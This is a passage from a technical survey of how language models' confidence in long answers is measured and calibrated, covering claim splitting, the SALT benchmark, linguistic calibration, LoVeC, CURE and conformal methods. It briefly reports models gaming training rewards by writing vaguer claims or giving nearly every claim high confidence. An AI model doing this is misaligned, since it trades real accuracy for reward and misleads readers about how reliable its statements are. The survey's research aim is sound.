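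Checkers also fail to confirm or refute claims even when they have the evidence. The checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) was wrong on 78 of 293 claims, and its most common error after finding the evidence was to reach no verdict. If a developer counts "no verdict" as "false", the fitted probabilities will be too low. The reference labels can be doubtful too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) flagged 344 of 1,749 examples from fact-checking datasets for possible ambiguity or labelling errors.

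Splitting a statement may not make it easier to check. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suggest that the benefit depends on the evidence supplied with each part. They asked the model Qwen3-14B whether each of a set of Twitter rumours was true. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

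| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Its parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Its parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Its parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Its parts with labels predicted by the model, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Its parts with labels predicted by the model, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

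Splitting helped most when people supplied both the labels and the matching evidence, which an automatic system doesn't have. It made the result much worse in the most realistic case in the table, which used predicted labels and unsorted evidence.

### Twenty claims at 95 percent

Even perfectly calibrated claim probabilities don't determine the probability that a whole text is correct. Let $p_i$ be the probability that claim $i$ is true, for $n$ claims. If errors are independent, the probability that all the claims are true is the product $\prod_i p_i$. For twenty claims at 0.95, this is $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. Without that assumption, it can lie anywhere between two limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

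$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Bigr) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

In the example, the limits are 0 and 0.95. The expected number of false claims, $\sum_i (1 - p_i)$, is 1 regardless of how the errors depend on each other. The table shows four patterns of error, all with an average accuracy of 95 percent per claim.

| Pattern of errors | Chance of no false claim | Chance of three or more | Expected false claims |
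|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one false claim in every text | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent errors | 0.36 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Half the texts easy (0.99 per claim), half hard (0.91) | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1 |
| All twenty claims false in 5 percent of texts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

The third pattern is probably the most realistic. Errors are independent within the easy texts and within the hard ones, but giving every claim a score of 0.95 doesn't distinguish the two groups. Scoring claims at 0.99 in easy texts and 0.91 in hard ones would make the product correct for both, at 0.82 and 0.15. Better claim scores can therefore remove some of the dependence between errors.

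The product can work well as an approximation. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (*Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, 2026) used it to estimate the probability that AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing a software bug. They split "the task succeeded" into necessary conditions, had a language model estimate the probability of each, and multiplied the results. On all three sets of tasks, this gave lower calibration errors and Brier scores than the alternatives they tested. However, those tasks have a clear test of success, and the conditions were meant to be independent, whereas the claims of a biography often overlap. For instance, the claim that Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics implies that she won a Nobel Prize.

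A sensible probability for a whole text doesn't prove that the probabilities of its parts are calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a wrong solution with ten steps, each given a confidence of 80 percent. The product is about 11 percent, which is sensible for the solution, although 80 percent may be far too high for many of the steps. The paper also tries using the lowest claim probability instead of the product. This is the upper Fréchet bound on the probability that every claim is correct, so if the claim probabilities are calibrated, it can only be right or too high.

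A developer can treat the product of the claims' probabilities as an ordinary confidence score and fit it to the share of texts that contain no error, which avoids having to choose a rule on theoretical grounds. This requires texts in which someone has checked every claim. For 100 texts of twenty claims each, someone would have to check 2,000 claims, and if 36 percent of the texts had no error, the margin of error for that share would still be about 9 percentage points.

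### Errors that occur together

Zhao and colleagues tested whether one false claim leads to others in biographies written by GPT-4o. They listed each biography's claims in order and measured the correlation between errors, which was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

Zhao and colleagues then changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a birth date, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, and the accuracy of all the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8 to 91.2 percent. Accuracy did fall with length, from 94.5 percent for 100-word biographies to 90.5 percent for 500-word ones. They attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well.

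These results don't justify multiplying the claim probabilities. The correlations compare each claim with the average for its own biography, so they can't show whether some biographies have many more errors than others. This is the dependence in the third row of the table, and the large accuracy gap between biographies of famous and obscure people in FActScore suggests that it matters.

### Which number to use

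The right number depends on what the reader will do with the text. Someone who wants one date from a biography needs only the probability that the date is correct. An editor who plans to correct the text needs the expected number of false claims, to estimate the work, and a good ranking of the claims by how doubtful they are, to decide where to start. The editor could also delete the most doubtful claims, and some statistical methods do this with a guarantee on the errors that remain. Someone who will publish a leaflet on drug doses without further checks needs the probability that it contains no errors, which depends most on how errors occur together.

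None of these numbers measures what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Every claim in it may be true, so the expected number of false claims could be zero. A model can improve its FActScore by including fewer claims.

One remedy is to add a claim about the text as a whole, such as "nothing essential is missing", and estimate its probability separately. If that probability is 0.6, the chance that the text is both accurate and complete can't exceed 0.6, however reliable the other claims are. But people often disagree on what is essential.

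### Long answers with exact solutions

Splitting a text into claims and checking those claims both produce errors, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the confidence scores or from the labels. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark called SALT. Each task has exactly one correct long answer, which a program computes in advance, so no judge is needed.

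The main results cover six tasks:

- predicting the output of a Python function
- deducing the truth values of logical variables
- multiplying matrices
- computing Kronecker products, which combine every entry of one matrix with every entry of another
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement
- listing all the words of a certain kind in a passage, in order

The answers contain about 55,000 items in total, such as single matrix entries or DNA letters. An item is correct only if it exactly matches the item at the same position in the solution. The researchers also grouped items into lines, such as the rows of a matrix. They tested over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and gave each task equal weight in the averages.

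Although the tasks are simple to state, on average only 38 percent of the items in the DNA answers were correct, compared with 68 percent in the Python task.

### Earlier errors and later ones

Later items were correct less often than earlier ones, and accuracy was much lower after earlier errors. When 15 percent of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was correct only about half the time. A difficult problem can cause both earlier and later errors, so this doesn't show that the earlier ones caused the later ones. The scoring rule also adds to the pattern, because skipping one item shifts all the later ones out of position, and most of them then count as wrong.

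An experiment on the DNA task gives better evidence of cause and effect. Amit and colleagues kept the original question, added or corrected errors in a model's earlier letters, and had the model write the next letter again. Averaged over the range of changes, adding errors lowered the chance of a correct letter by 21 percentage points, and correcting errors raised it by 8. The accuracy of the whole earlier answer had about twice as much effect as the accuracy of the last ten letters.

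Amit and colleagues describe answer length as a limited, secondary influence because 95 percent of the decline associated with it had occurred by 67 letters. This seems to understate its importance, since they estimate that even when all the earlier letters were correct, the chance of a correct next letter fell from 92 percent at the start to about 23 percent in the longest answers. But they didn't vary length at random, so this is only an association.

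The contrast with GPT-4o's biographies is large. One possible reason is that a model copying a long sequence uses its earlier output to keep its place, so wrong letters make it lose track. A wrong birth date doesn't make it harder for a model to recall an actor's films. The interventions also differed in size, since Zhao and colleagues falsified only one sentence.

### Finding the wrong item

A reader with one long answer needs to know which parts of it to check. AUROC measured over many answers can be misleading here. If a model assigns high confidence to every item in an easy answer and low confidence to every item in a hard one, the overall AUROC can be high even if the scores don't separate right items from wrong ones within either answer.

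Amit and colleagues therefore also compared items within the same answer. For many models, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The labels were exact, so a judge's errors can't explain these weak results.

Across all answers combined, the scores ranked lines significantly better than items. A system might therefore identify a suspicious row of a matrix without showing which entry is wrong, which is still useful if recalculating a row takes little compute.

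Scores based on token probabilities outperformed the models' stated confidence in calibration and ranking. The total log-probability of an item or line gave the best ranking. Amit and colleagues didn't test agreement among repeated answers.

They also compared ways of converting scores to probabilities. Replacing each score with the observed accuracy of its bin gave the lowest calibration error but made the ranking worse, since binning can create ties and reversals. A developer who needs both good calibration and good ranking could show readers the binned probability and use the original score to decide what to check first.

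### The effect of reasoning

Amit and colleagues measured the effect of written reasoning by comparing models trained to reason against otherwise identical models without that training, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning against ordinary prompts. They report that reasoning increased the share of correct items by 78.2 percent and reduced calibration error by 60.8 percent, but lowered AUROC by 23.3 percent.

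These are relative changes, so a fall of 23.3 percent would take an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.58. The paper's appendix gives much smaller median falls: about 5 percent for models trained to reason, 2 percent for step-by-step prompts, and 11.6 percent for both together. All the figures show a fall, but the typical one may be far smaller than the headline number.

The better calibration seems to come from higher accuracy, since Amit and colleagues found no separate benefit from reasoning once they took accuracy into account. But among the 16 models that got at least 60 percent of items right, the more accurate ones had larger calibration errors.

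Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning made agreement among repeated answers badly calibrated. This does not necessarily contradict the improvement in SALT, because the two studies measured different scores. Agreement compares the results of separate attempts, and different chains of reasoning can lead to different results. The scores in SALT come from the tokens of one final answer, written after the reasoning. The reasoning has largely settled that answer, so the tokens can have high probabilities whether the answer is right or wrong.

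For example, a model's right answer might win the vote with an agreement of only 0.4, even though the model gives the final tokens of each attempt a probability of 0.97. If another model always gives 0.97 and reasoning raises its accuracy from 50 to 90 percent, its calibration error falls from 0.47 to 0.07, but the constant probability still ranks answers no better than chance. The example is simplified, because Amit and colleagues fitted their scores to a range from 0 to 1 before measuring calibration, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues used the agreement directly.

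### From exact tasks to prose

SALT's tasks resemble tables, converted data and program output more than essays. Each answer has only one acceptable wording and order, so a low token probability can't reflect a choice between "doctor" and "physician". Prose allows such choices, which should make it harder for token scores. But prose should be easier to get right, because leaving one film out of a biography doesn't make every later statement false. When Amit and colleagues matched items in order while allowing for gaps, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task.

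Comparisons with other benchmarks don't settle the matter. Models that were more accurate on SALT also tended to be more accurate on established tests, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85, but this concerns accuracy, not confidence scores. When Amit and colleagues compared the rankings of the confidence scores themselves, SALT agreed fairly well with AIME, a set of competition maths problems (0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for calibration error, using lines), and weakly with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Neither benchmark contains long prose.

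The figures for how errors spread should therefore not be applied to biographies, where more direct evidence shows a much weaker effect. The scores' poor ranking within single answers is more likely to carry over, because the varied wording of prose adds to the difficulties they already have with exact tasks.

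## Long texts that state their own confidence

A model can also write its confidence into the text, for example "I estimate a 30 percent chance that the bridge opened in 1930". Readers see the doubt next to the statement, and nobody has to split the text afterwards. To train a model to do this, developers need a definition of calibration that applies to a whole page of text.

### From a correct text to a correct forecast

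*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's calibration by the forecasts a reader makes after reading its text. In the paper's example, a doctor reads a model's note about a patient and has to decide which condition the patient has. The doctor might then give condition A a probability of 0.6 and condition B 0.4. The model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if the forecasts the doctor makes from its notes are calibrated.

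Let $z$ be the text, $x$ a related question, $y$ its correct answer and $f(x,z)$ the reader's probabilities for the possible answers. If $\hat{y}$ is the answer that the reader finds most likely, the condition is

$$\Pr\bigl(y = \hat{y} \mid f(x,z)_{\hat{y}} = p\bigr) = p.$$

This is the definition of calibration for a classifier, with the reader in the classifier's place. The event being forecast is that the reader's preferred answer is correct, which anyone with an answer key can check. It replaces the event that the text is correct, which is hard to define for a page that is partly right. A text that contains a false statement can still lead to calibrated forecasts if it expresses enough doubt about that statement.

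The drawback is that calibration now depends on the reader and the questions as well as the text. A paragraph that uses the word "probably" may be calibrated for a reader who takes it to mean 70 percent but not for one who takes it to mean 90 percent.

### Training a model to inform a reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using trivia questions reworded as requests for a paragraph. The first stage teaches the model to express doubt. For each of 10,000 requests, the base model writes eight paragraphs, and another model, Claude 2, merges them into one summary. The summary states high confidence in claims that appear in most of the eight paragraphs and low confidence in rare ones. Llama then learns to write such summaries directly, so in use it needs only one attempt.

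The second stage is reinforcement learning. A simulated reader receives the question and the new paragraph, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that this reader assigns to the correct answer, $\log f(x,z)_y$. The reader consists of two small networks trained to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the answers the paragraph offers, and the other assigns each a probability.

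The reward is a proper scoring rule, so it is highest on average when the paragraph conveys the real odds of each answer. A deliberately wrong answer doesn't raise the reward, since it leaves the correct answer with almost no probability.

### Simulated and human readers

In the main tests, readers answered a new question using only the model's paragraph, not their own knowledge. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the two stages and for a version of Llama trained only to be factually correct.

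| Test | Trained for correctness | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Claude as reader | 63% / 0.37 | 61% / 0.17 | 65% / 0.11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 60% / 0.40 | 57% / 0.16 | 60% / 0.12 |
| Science exams, Claude as reader | 56% / 0.44 | 55% / 0.31 | 57% / 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions, Claude as reader | 38% / 0.62 | 39% / 0.39 | 39% / 0.34 |
| Claims in biographies, Claude as judge | 40% / 0.60 | 44% / 0.30 | 47% / 0.27 |

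The first column is an easy baseline to beat. Its paragraphs state no confidence, so Band and colleagues counted them as 100 percent sure, which makes the calibration error the share of wrong answers. A harder baseline samples eight paragraphs each time and has Claude summarise them. Its error on trivia was 0.11, which the trained model matched with a single paragraph. The trained model's confidence also varied widely and followed accuracy closely on trivia, so it wasn't just giving its average accuracy. On biomedical questions its error was still 0.34, probably because confidence fell less than accuracy did.

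The human result covers 1,008 questions, but the readers were far from typical. Band and colleagues told them to take the paragraphs literally and trained them on examples with explicit percentages. Of 117 candidates, 15 passed two rounds of tests, and the researchers later removed five whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude's. Even so, human and simulated confidence in the final model's answers correlated at only 0.63. The experiment shows that careful readers can use the stated percentages, but not how ordinary readers interpret a phrase like "I believe".

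### How people read stated confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested 301 people without such screening. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). Participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

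With ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which the participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out much of the information in the models' probabilities.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence was lowest with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Longer explanations raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

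Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and ranked answers better. This only simulates the effect of matched wording, because each participant had seen a mixture of matching and mismatched wording. The participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because recognising that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone which answer is better.

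Numbers would avoid some of the ambiguity in words. In an experiment in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), people translated the same probability phrases from UN climate reports into very different numbers. Suppose half of all readers take "likely" to mean 60 percent, half take it to mean 90 percent, and claims labeled "likely" are true 75 percent of the time. An evaluator who translates "likely" as 75 percent, the average reading, would find perfect calibration even though every reader is off by 15 points.

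Band and colleagues' biography test has this weakness, since Claude interpreted verbal hedges using a fixed list in which "likely" means 0.75 and "possible" 0.3. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead represents each hedge as a spread of perceived confidence, but it estimates the spread with language models, which may not be good substitutes for people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's reading of a probability word shifts with its own belief in the statement. A researcher who worked on another comparison wrote in Fortune (2026) that models and people often attach different numbers to words such as "probably".

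Even hedges that people understand are useful only if they appear on the claims that are likely to be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), a study of 404 people answering medical questions, first-person hedges made participants less inclined to agree with the system. That helps when the system is wrong, but it can also lead people to reject correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed on an AI's actual errors with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. Both made the AI seem about equally unsure, but people who saw hedges based on the model's uncertainty went along with its errors 13.8 percentage points more often.

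### A score after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, avoid verbal hedges by training a model to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A judge compares the sentence with web pages about the subject and grades its factual accuracy, also from 0 to 10. With the score $c$ and the grade $f$ both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward increases with

$$f \log c + (1-f)\log(1-c).$$

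For a given grade, this is highest when $c = f$. If the model can't predict the grade exactly, its best score is the average grade of such sentences. The score is therefore an expected grade. It is a probability of being correct only if every grade is 0 or 10.

The training has two versions. In the online version, the model writes several scored texts for each request, and training favours those with higher rewards. The judge is a frozen copy of the same model, because GPT-4o would have cost too much. In the preference version, GPT-4o grades the sentences of a finished text, and the model learns to prefer those grades to random ones.

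Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on topics from people's conversations with chatbots. The table shows Llama's results on held-out topics from the same collection, with GPT-4o as the judge. All the methods scored existing texts, so none could do better by writing easier sentences. ECE-M is the calibration error for graded labels.

| Method | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation with grades |
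|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Agreement among sampled texts (LUQ) | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
| Supervised training on GPT-4o's grades | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| Preference version | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| Online version | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |

The original model's low calibration error is misleading, because its scores had almost no relation to the grades, much like those of a forecaster who always gives the same probability. LUQ ranked sentences about as well as the trained models, so LoVeC's advantage over it is mainly better calibration. Fitting LUQ's scores to labelled sentences might have achieved part of that improvement. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ, because it needs to generate only one text.

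The advantage held on biographies, which were not in the training data. On these, the online version had a Brier score of 0.085 and an ECE-M of 0.04, compared with 0.20 and 0.30 for LUQ. Averaging the preference version's scores with LUQ's improved the rank correlation by about 5 points, so the two methods seem to detect partly different errors.

### Reasoning about each claim first

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning and a list of separate claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, before it writes the answer. The system drops claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold and writes the answer from the rest, with their scores attached. Removing claims by score doesn't affect the calibration of those that remain, provided the final rewriting adds nothing new.

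Training Llama 3.1 8B takes three stages:

1. **Format.** The model learns from examples to list claims with confidences. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.
2. **Confidence.** VeriScore, an automatic checker that searches for evidence, labels the claims. Another language model corrects the confidences to fit the labels, and the model learns to prefer the corrected version of the same claims.
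3. **Correctness.** Each true claim earns $1 - 0.6$ and each false one costs 0.6. A claim with probability $q$ of being true earns $q - 0.6$ on average, so it is worth including only if $q$ exceeds 0.6. This stage does not directly train the words and numbers that express confidence.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding correctness and calibration together, with a Brier term. About 95 percent of the stated confidences were then above 0.9. As more claims became true, giving every claim high confidence became an easy way to earn reward. The reward also covered a whole list of claims at once, so it varied much more with how many were true than with how well calibrated the confidences were.

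On FactBench, a set of requests for factual information, 84.4 percent of CURE's claims were correct, compared with 77.1 percent for L2RF, an earlier method that rewards correctness. On biographies the figures were 65.9 and 47.1 percent, a difference of about 19 percentage points, or the 39.9 percent relative gain in the paper's headline result.

The confidence results are weaker. The last column below is the Brier score for the same claims if every claim were given the average accuracy as its probability.

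| Test and model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, CURE | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.195 | 0.132 |
| Biographies, original Llama | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Biographies, CURE | 0.189 | 0.676 | 0.268 | 0.225 |

CURE's Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's on both tests. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence, but that can't explain why the original model also ranked claims slightly better. The second stage, which they call calibration optimisation, raised AUROC on FactBench from 0.605 to 0.648 but left the calibration error almost unchanged (0.157 before and 0.159 after). CURE therefore looks more useful for choosing which claims to drop than for estimating how likely each one is to be correct.

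### Vague claims are safer

A model can lower its error rate by writing less specific claims. "She was born in the twentieth century" is more likely to be true than a claim that gives the year, and a model can give calibrated confidences for both. Band and colleagues suspect this is why their first-stage model wrote more accurate biographies than the model trained for correctness. In one pair of biographies of a racing-car designer, the model trained for correctness gives his year of birth and dates several career moves, while the linguistically calibrated model gives no years.

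Their trivia reward discourages this, because a paragraph too vague to answer the question gives the correct answer no probability. A count of true claims, as in the biography test and CURE's third stage, gives a vague claim as much credit as a precise one. Liu and Wang partly check for this with FactRBench, which lists facts a good answer should contain. They report that CURE included about as many of these as the original model. Raising the confidence threshold makes the remaining claims more accurate but leaves out more facts.

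### Learning from a fallible judge

A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to predict those verdicts. If the judge is too lenient, the model learns to state confidences that are too high, and a test with the same judge can still show perfect calibration.

CURE is exposed to this problem because VeriScore supplies the labels for both training and testing. LoVeC's online version has a better test because a copy of the model judged its outputs in training, while GPT-4o judged them in testing. But both judges used the same collected pages, so a true fact missing from them could count as false in both training and testing.

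Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 312 sentences. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the people's average grade was 0.88, close to the 0.91 between the two people. This supports using GPT-4o to rank sentences, but it is little evidence of calibration, because a judge that gave every sentence half the human grade would still have a rank correlation of 1. Developers could correct numerical scores by refitting them to human verdicts, but they would have to rewrite verbal hedges.

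## Statistical guarantees for selected outputs

Recalibration attaches a probability to each output without changing the output. In conformal prediction, which statisticians developed in the 1990s, the user instead chooses a success rate, such as 90 percent, and the method adjusts what it returns to reach that rate. It may return several answers instead of one, or delete doubtful sentences. The rate holds on average over many cases, however good the model is.

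### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, the developer records a score for the correct option, such as one minus the probability the model assigns to it. Higher scores mean the option is less plausible under the model. The developer then uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, the method returns every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

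This set contains the correct option 90 percent of the time if the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of the new question's correct option is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

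In general, with $n$ labelled cases and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. If no two scores are equal,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the set contains the correct option}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With only eight labelled cases and a 90 percent target, $k$ would be 9. There is no ninth score, so the method has to return every option.

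Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability fails if the new questions are harder than the old ones, or if the model has changed since the old ones were answered.

The 90 percent is also an average over the possible sets of labelled cases. With 99 cases, the success rate of a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one developer's threshold may succeed 87 percent of the time and another's 93 percent. The guarantee holds for any score, but with a useless score the method has to return nearly every option to meet the target.

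### Sets of answers that include a correct one

Free-form questions have too many possible answers to list and score, so methods for them sample from the model until the set of samples probably contains a correct answer. Victor Quach and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, Conformal Language Modeling. Its three thresholds determine when to stop sampling, which answers are too poor to keep, and which are too similar to an answer already in the set.

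*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) presents a method that generates all the answers first and then filters them for quality and variety. The final set contains a correct answer only if the model generates one and at least one correct answer passes both filters. The success rates of the three stages therefore multiply, so three stages at 96.6 percent each give 90 percent overall. Because each stage has its own threshold, the method needs fewer correctness checks, which matters when a radiologist has to read the generated reports to check them.

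Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, predict how many samples a question needs before the model has written any answer:

1. **Estimate.** A small predictor reads the question and estimates the chance $f$ that a single answer will be correct. The chance that $k$ independent answers are all wrong is $(1-f)^k$, so keeping it at or below $\alpha$ takes $\ln\alpha / \ln(1-f)$ answers, rounded up.
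2. **Count.** For each labelled question, the developer samples up to 25 answers and records how many it took to get a correct one. If all 25 are wrong, the count is 26.
3. **Correct.** The developer measures by how much each count exceeded its estimate, ranks these shortfalls, and picks one by the same rule as before. The method adds it to the estimate for every new question.
4. **Sample or decline.** If the total is 25 or less, the model generates that many answers. Otherwise the method declines to answer.

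Before any correction, a 90 percent target requires 5 answers for a question with $f = 0.4$ and 22 for one with $f = 0.1$. A question with $f = 0.05$ would require 45, so the method would decline it.

A refusal counts as a success because, in the theory, it is equivalent to returning every possible answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini finds a correct answer within 25 attempts only about 85 percent of the time, so no method can reach 90 percent without refusals. Conformal Language Modeling, which answers either every question or none, refused all of them at targets above 80 percent. At a target of about 90 percent, Shahrokhi and colleagues' best version returned a set with a correct answer for at least 45 percent of questions on MATH and two other datasets, so refusals could make up as much as half of its successes.

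Sets of answers are most useful when the user can test them, for example by running several candidate programs. Someone who asks about a drug dose and gets five figures, one of which is probably right, still has to find out which.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single text, made less specific until it is likely to be true. The method splits the text into claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score at or below a cut-off. A language model then merges the remaining claims into a new text.

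To find the cut-off, the developer needs texts in which someone has checked every claim. Suppose a biography has three true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two false ones with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The highest score of a false claim is 0.6, so keeping only claims that score above 0.6 removes both false claims, though it also removes the true claim at 0.5. The developer records the highest score of a false claim in each of 99 texts and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off. By the rank argument, there is a 90 percent chance that no false claim in a new text scores above the cut-off, in which case every claim that remains is true.

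This method sets the cut-off using whole texts, so it doesn't require an assumption about how errors in separate claims occur together, as multiplying the claims' probabilities would.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and checked the claims by hand. The scoring method that worked best was to count how often a claim reappeared in five other answers to the same prompt. The figures below are approximate.

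| Prompts | Entirely correct before | Entirely correct after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Search-engine questions (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | 25% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 75% | 90% | 10% |

Trimming makes the biographies much more accurate but also removes much of their content. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 described four people of that name, and the trimmed text kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. The samples were also small. Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other. The average result was very close to the target, but results across splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

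### A stated probability for the trimmed text

As with recalibrated scores, a 90 percent average can hide large differences between topics. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that when they used a single cut-off for biographies of people sampled from Wikipedia, the error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's page. Letting the cut-off depend on features of the prompt brought the error rate close to the target in each popularity group, but it removed more claims from biographies of obscure people.

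They also tried to keep more of the text by combining four scores, with weights chosen to retain as many claims as possible. On medical questions, with a 90 percent guarantee, this kept an average of 39 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims, compared with 24 percent using Mohri and Hashimoto's score.

Their other remedy replaces the fixed target with a success rate chosen for each answer, with the aim of keeping at least 70 percent of the claims. That rate is reported alongside the text. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90 percent guarantee meant deleting nearly the whole answer, but nearly all of it could be kept with a 63 percent guarantee.

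The stated rates are calibrated. If $\ell$ is the rate stated for an answer, $I$ a range of rates and $G$ a group of prompts, the method can guarantee that

$$\Pr(\text{all remaining claims are true} \mid \ell \in I,\ G) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \ell \in I,\ G].$$

For example, between 70 and 80 percent of the answers about heart disease with stated rates in that range should be free of false claims. The developer must choose the ranges and groups in advance. In tests on 500 medical questions at a time, the stated rates ran from 50 to 85 percent and closely matched the observed rates.

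This comes close to a calibrated probability that a long text is correct, but it applies to the trimmed text and depends on the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each claim by whether it agreed with a reference answer, and a language model had written some of those references. On the biographies, the available scores were so weak that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per text in their main results, so a stated probability of 80 percent means an 80 percent chance of no more than three false claims.

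### One method for text, images and agents

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats answer sets and claim removal as two cases of one general method. The developer supplies a *selection function*, which turns the model's raw outputs into what the user sees and becomes more cautious as a setting $\lambda$ rises. An *admissibility function* grades the result as pass or fail, or on a scale. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ at which the average grade on $n$ labelled cases is at least $\gamma(n+1)/n$, and the expected grade of a new case is then at least $\gamma$. With 99 cases, pass-or-fail grades and $\gamma = 0.9$, this requires 90 passes, the same number as in the rank argument.

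| Task | What the selection function does | What counts as admissible |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | Samples answers until one scores high enough | At least one answer is correct |
| Long text | Keeps claims above a cut-off | Every remaining claim is true |
| Image from a risky prompt | Alters the prompt until the image scores high enough | The image does not copy a training image |
| Ambiguous question to a chatbot | Asks for details until the question seems clear | The final question is unambiguous |
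| Task on a website | Repeats the task until an attempt seems successful | At least one attempt succeeds |

Earlier theory required that a more cautious setting never make any individual result worse. Conf-Gen requires this only on average. The image task needs this weaker condition because a heavily altered prompt could occasionally produce a closer copy than a lightly altered one.

The image experiment used prompts known to make the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 reproduce pictures from its training data. A language model replaced more and more of each prompt, starting with the words that seemed most responsible for the copying, and Stable Diffusion drew a new image each time. The system returned the first image whose score, computed from the generator's internal signals, suggested that it wasn't a copy. Ten people compared each image with the training picture, and the image's grade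 was the share who judged that it wasn't a copy. A guarantee of 0.9 therefore means that, on average, at least nine in ten raters would judge the same.

An image can be original without being correct. It passes the test even if it has nothing to do with the prompt, as long as it doesn't copy the training picture. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues recorded unrelated images separately and report that most of the returned images also kept the subject of the original picture, but the guarantee doesn't cover this. The chatbot's guarantee doesn't cover correctness either, since a clear question can still get a wrong answer. For the website tasks, a language model judged whether each attempt succeeded, so the guarantee applies to that model's judgments.

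### Marking the reliable part of an enlarged photograph

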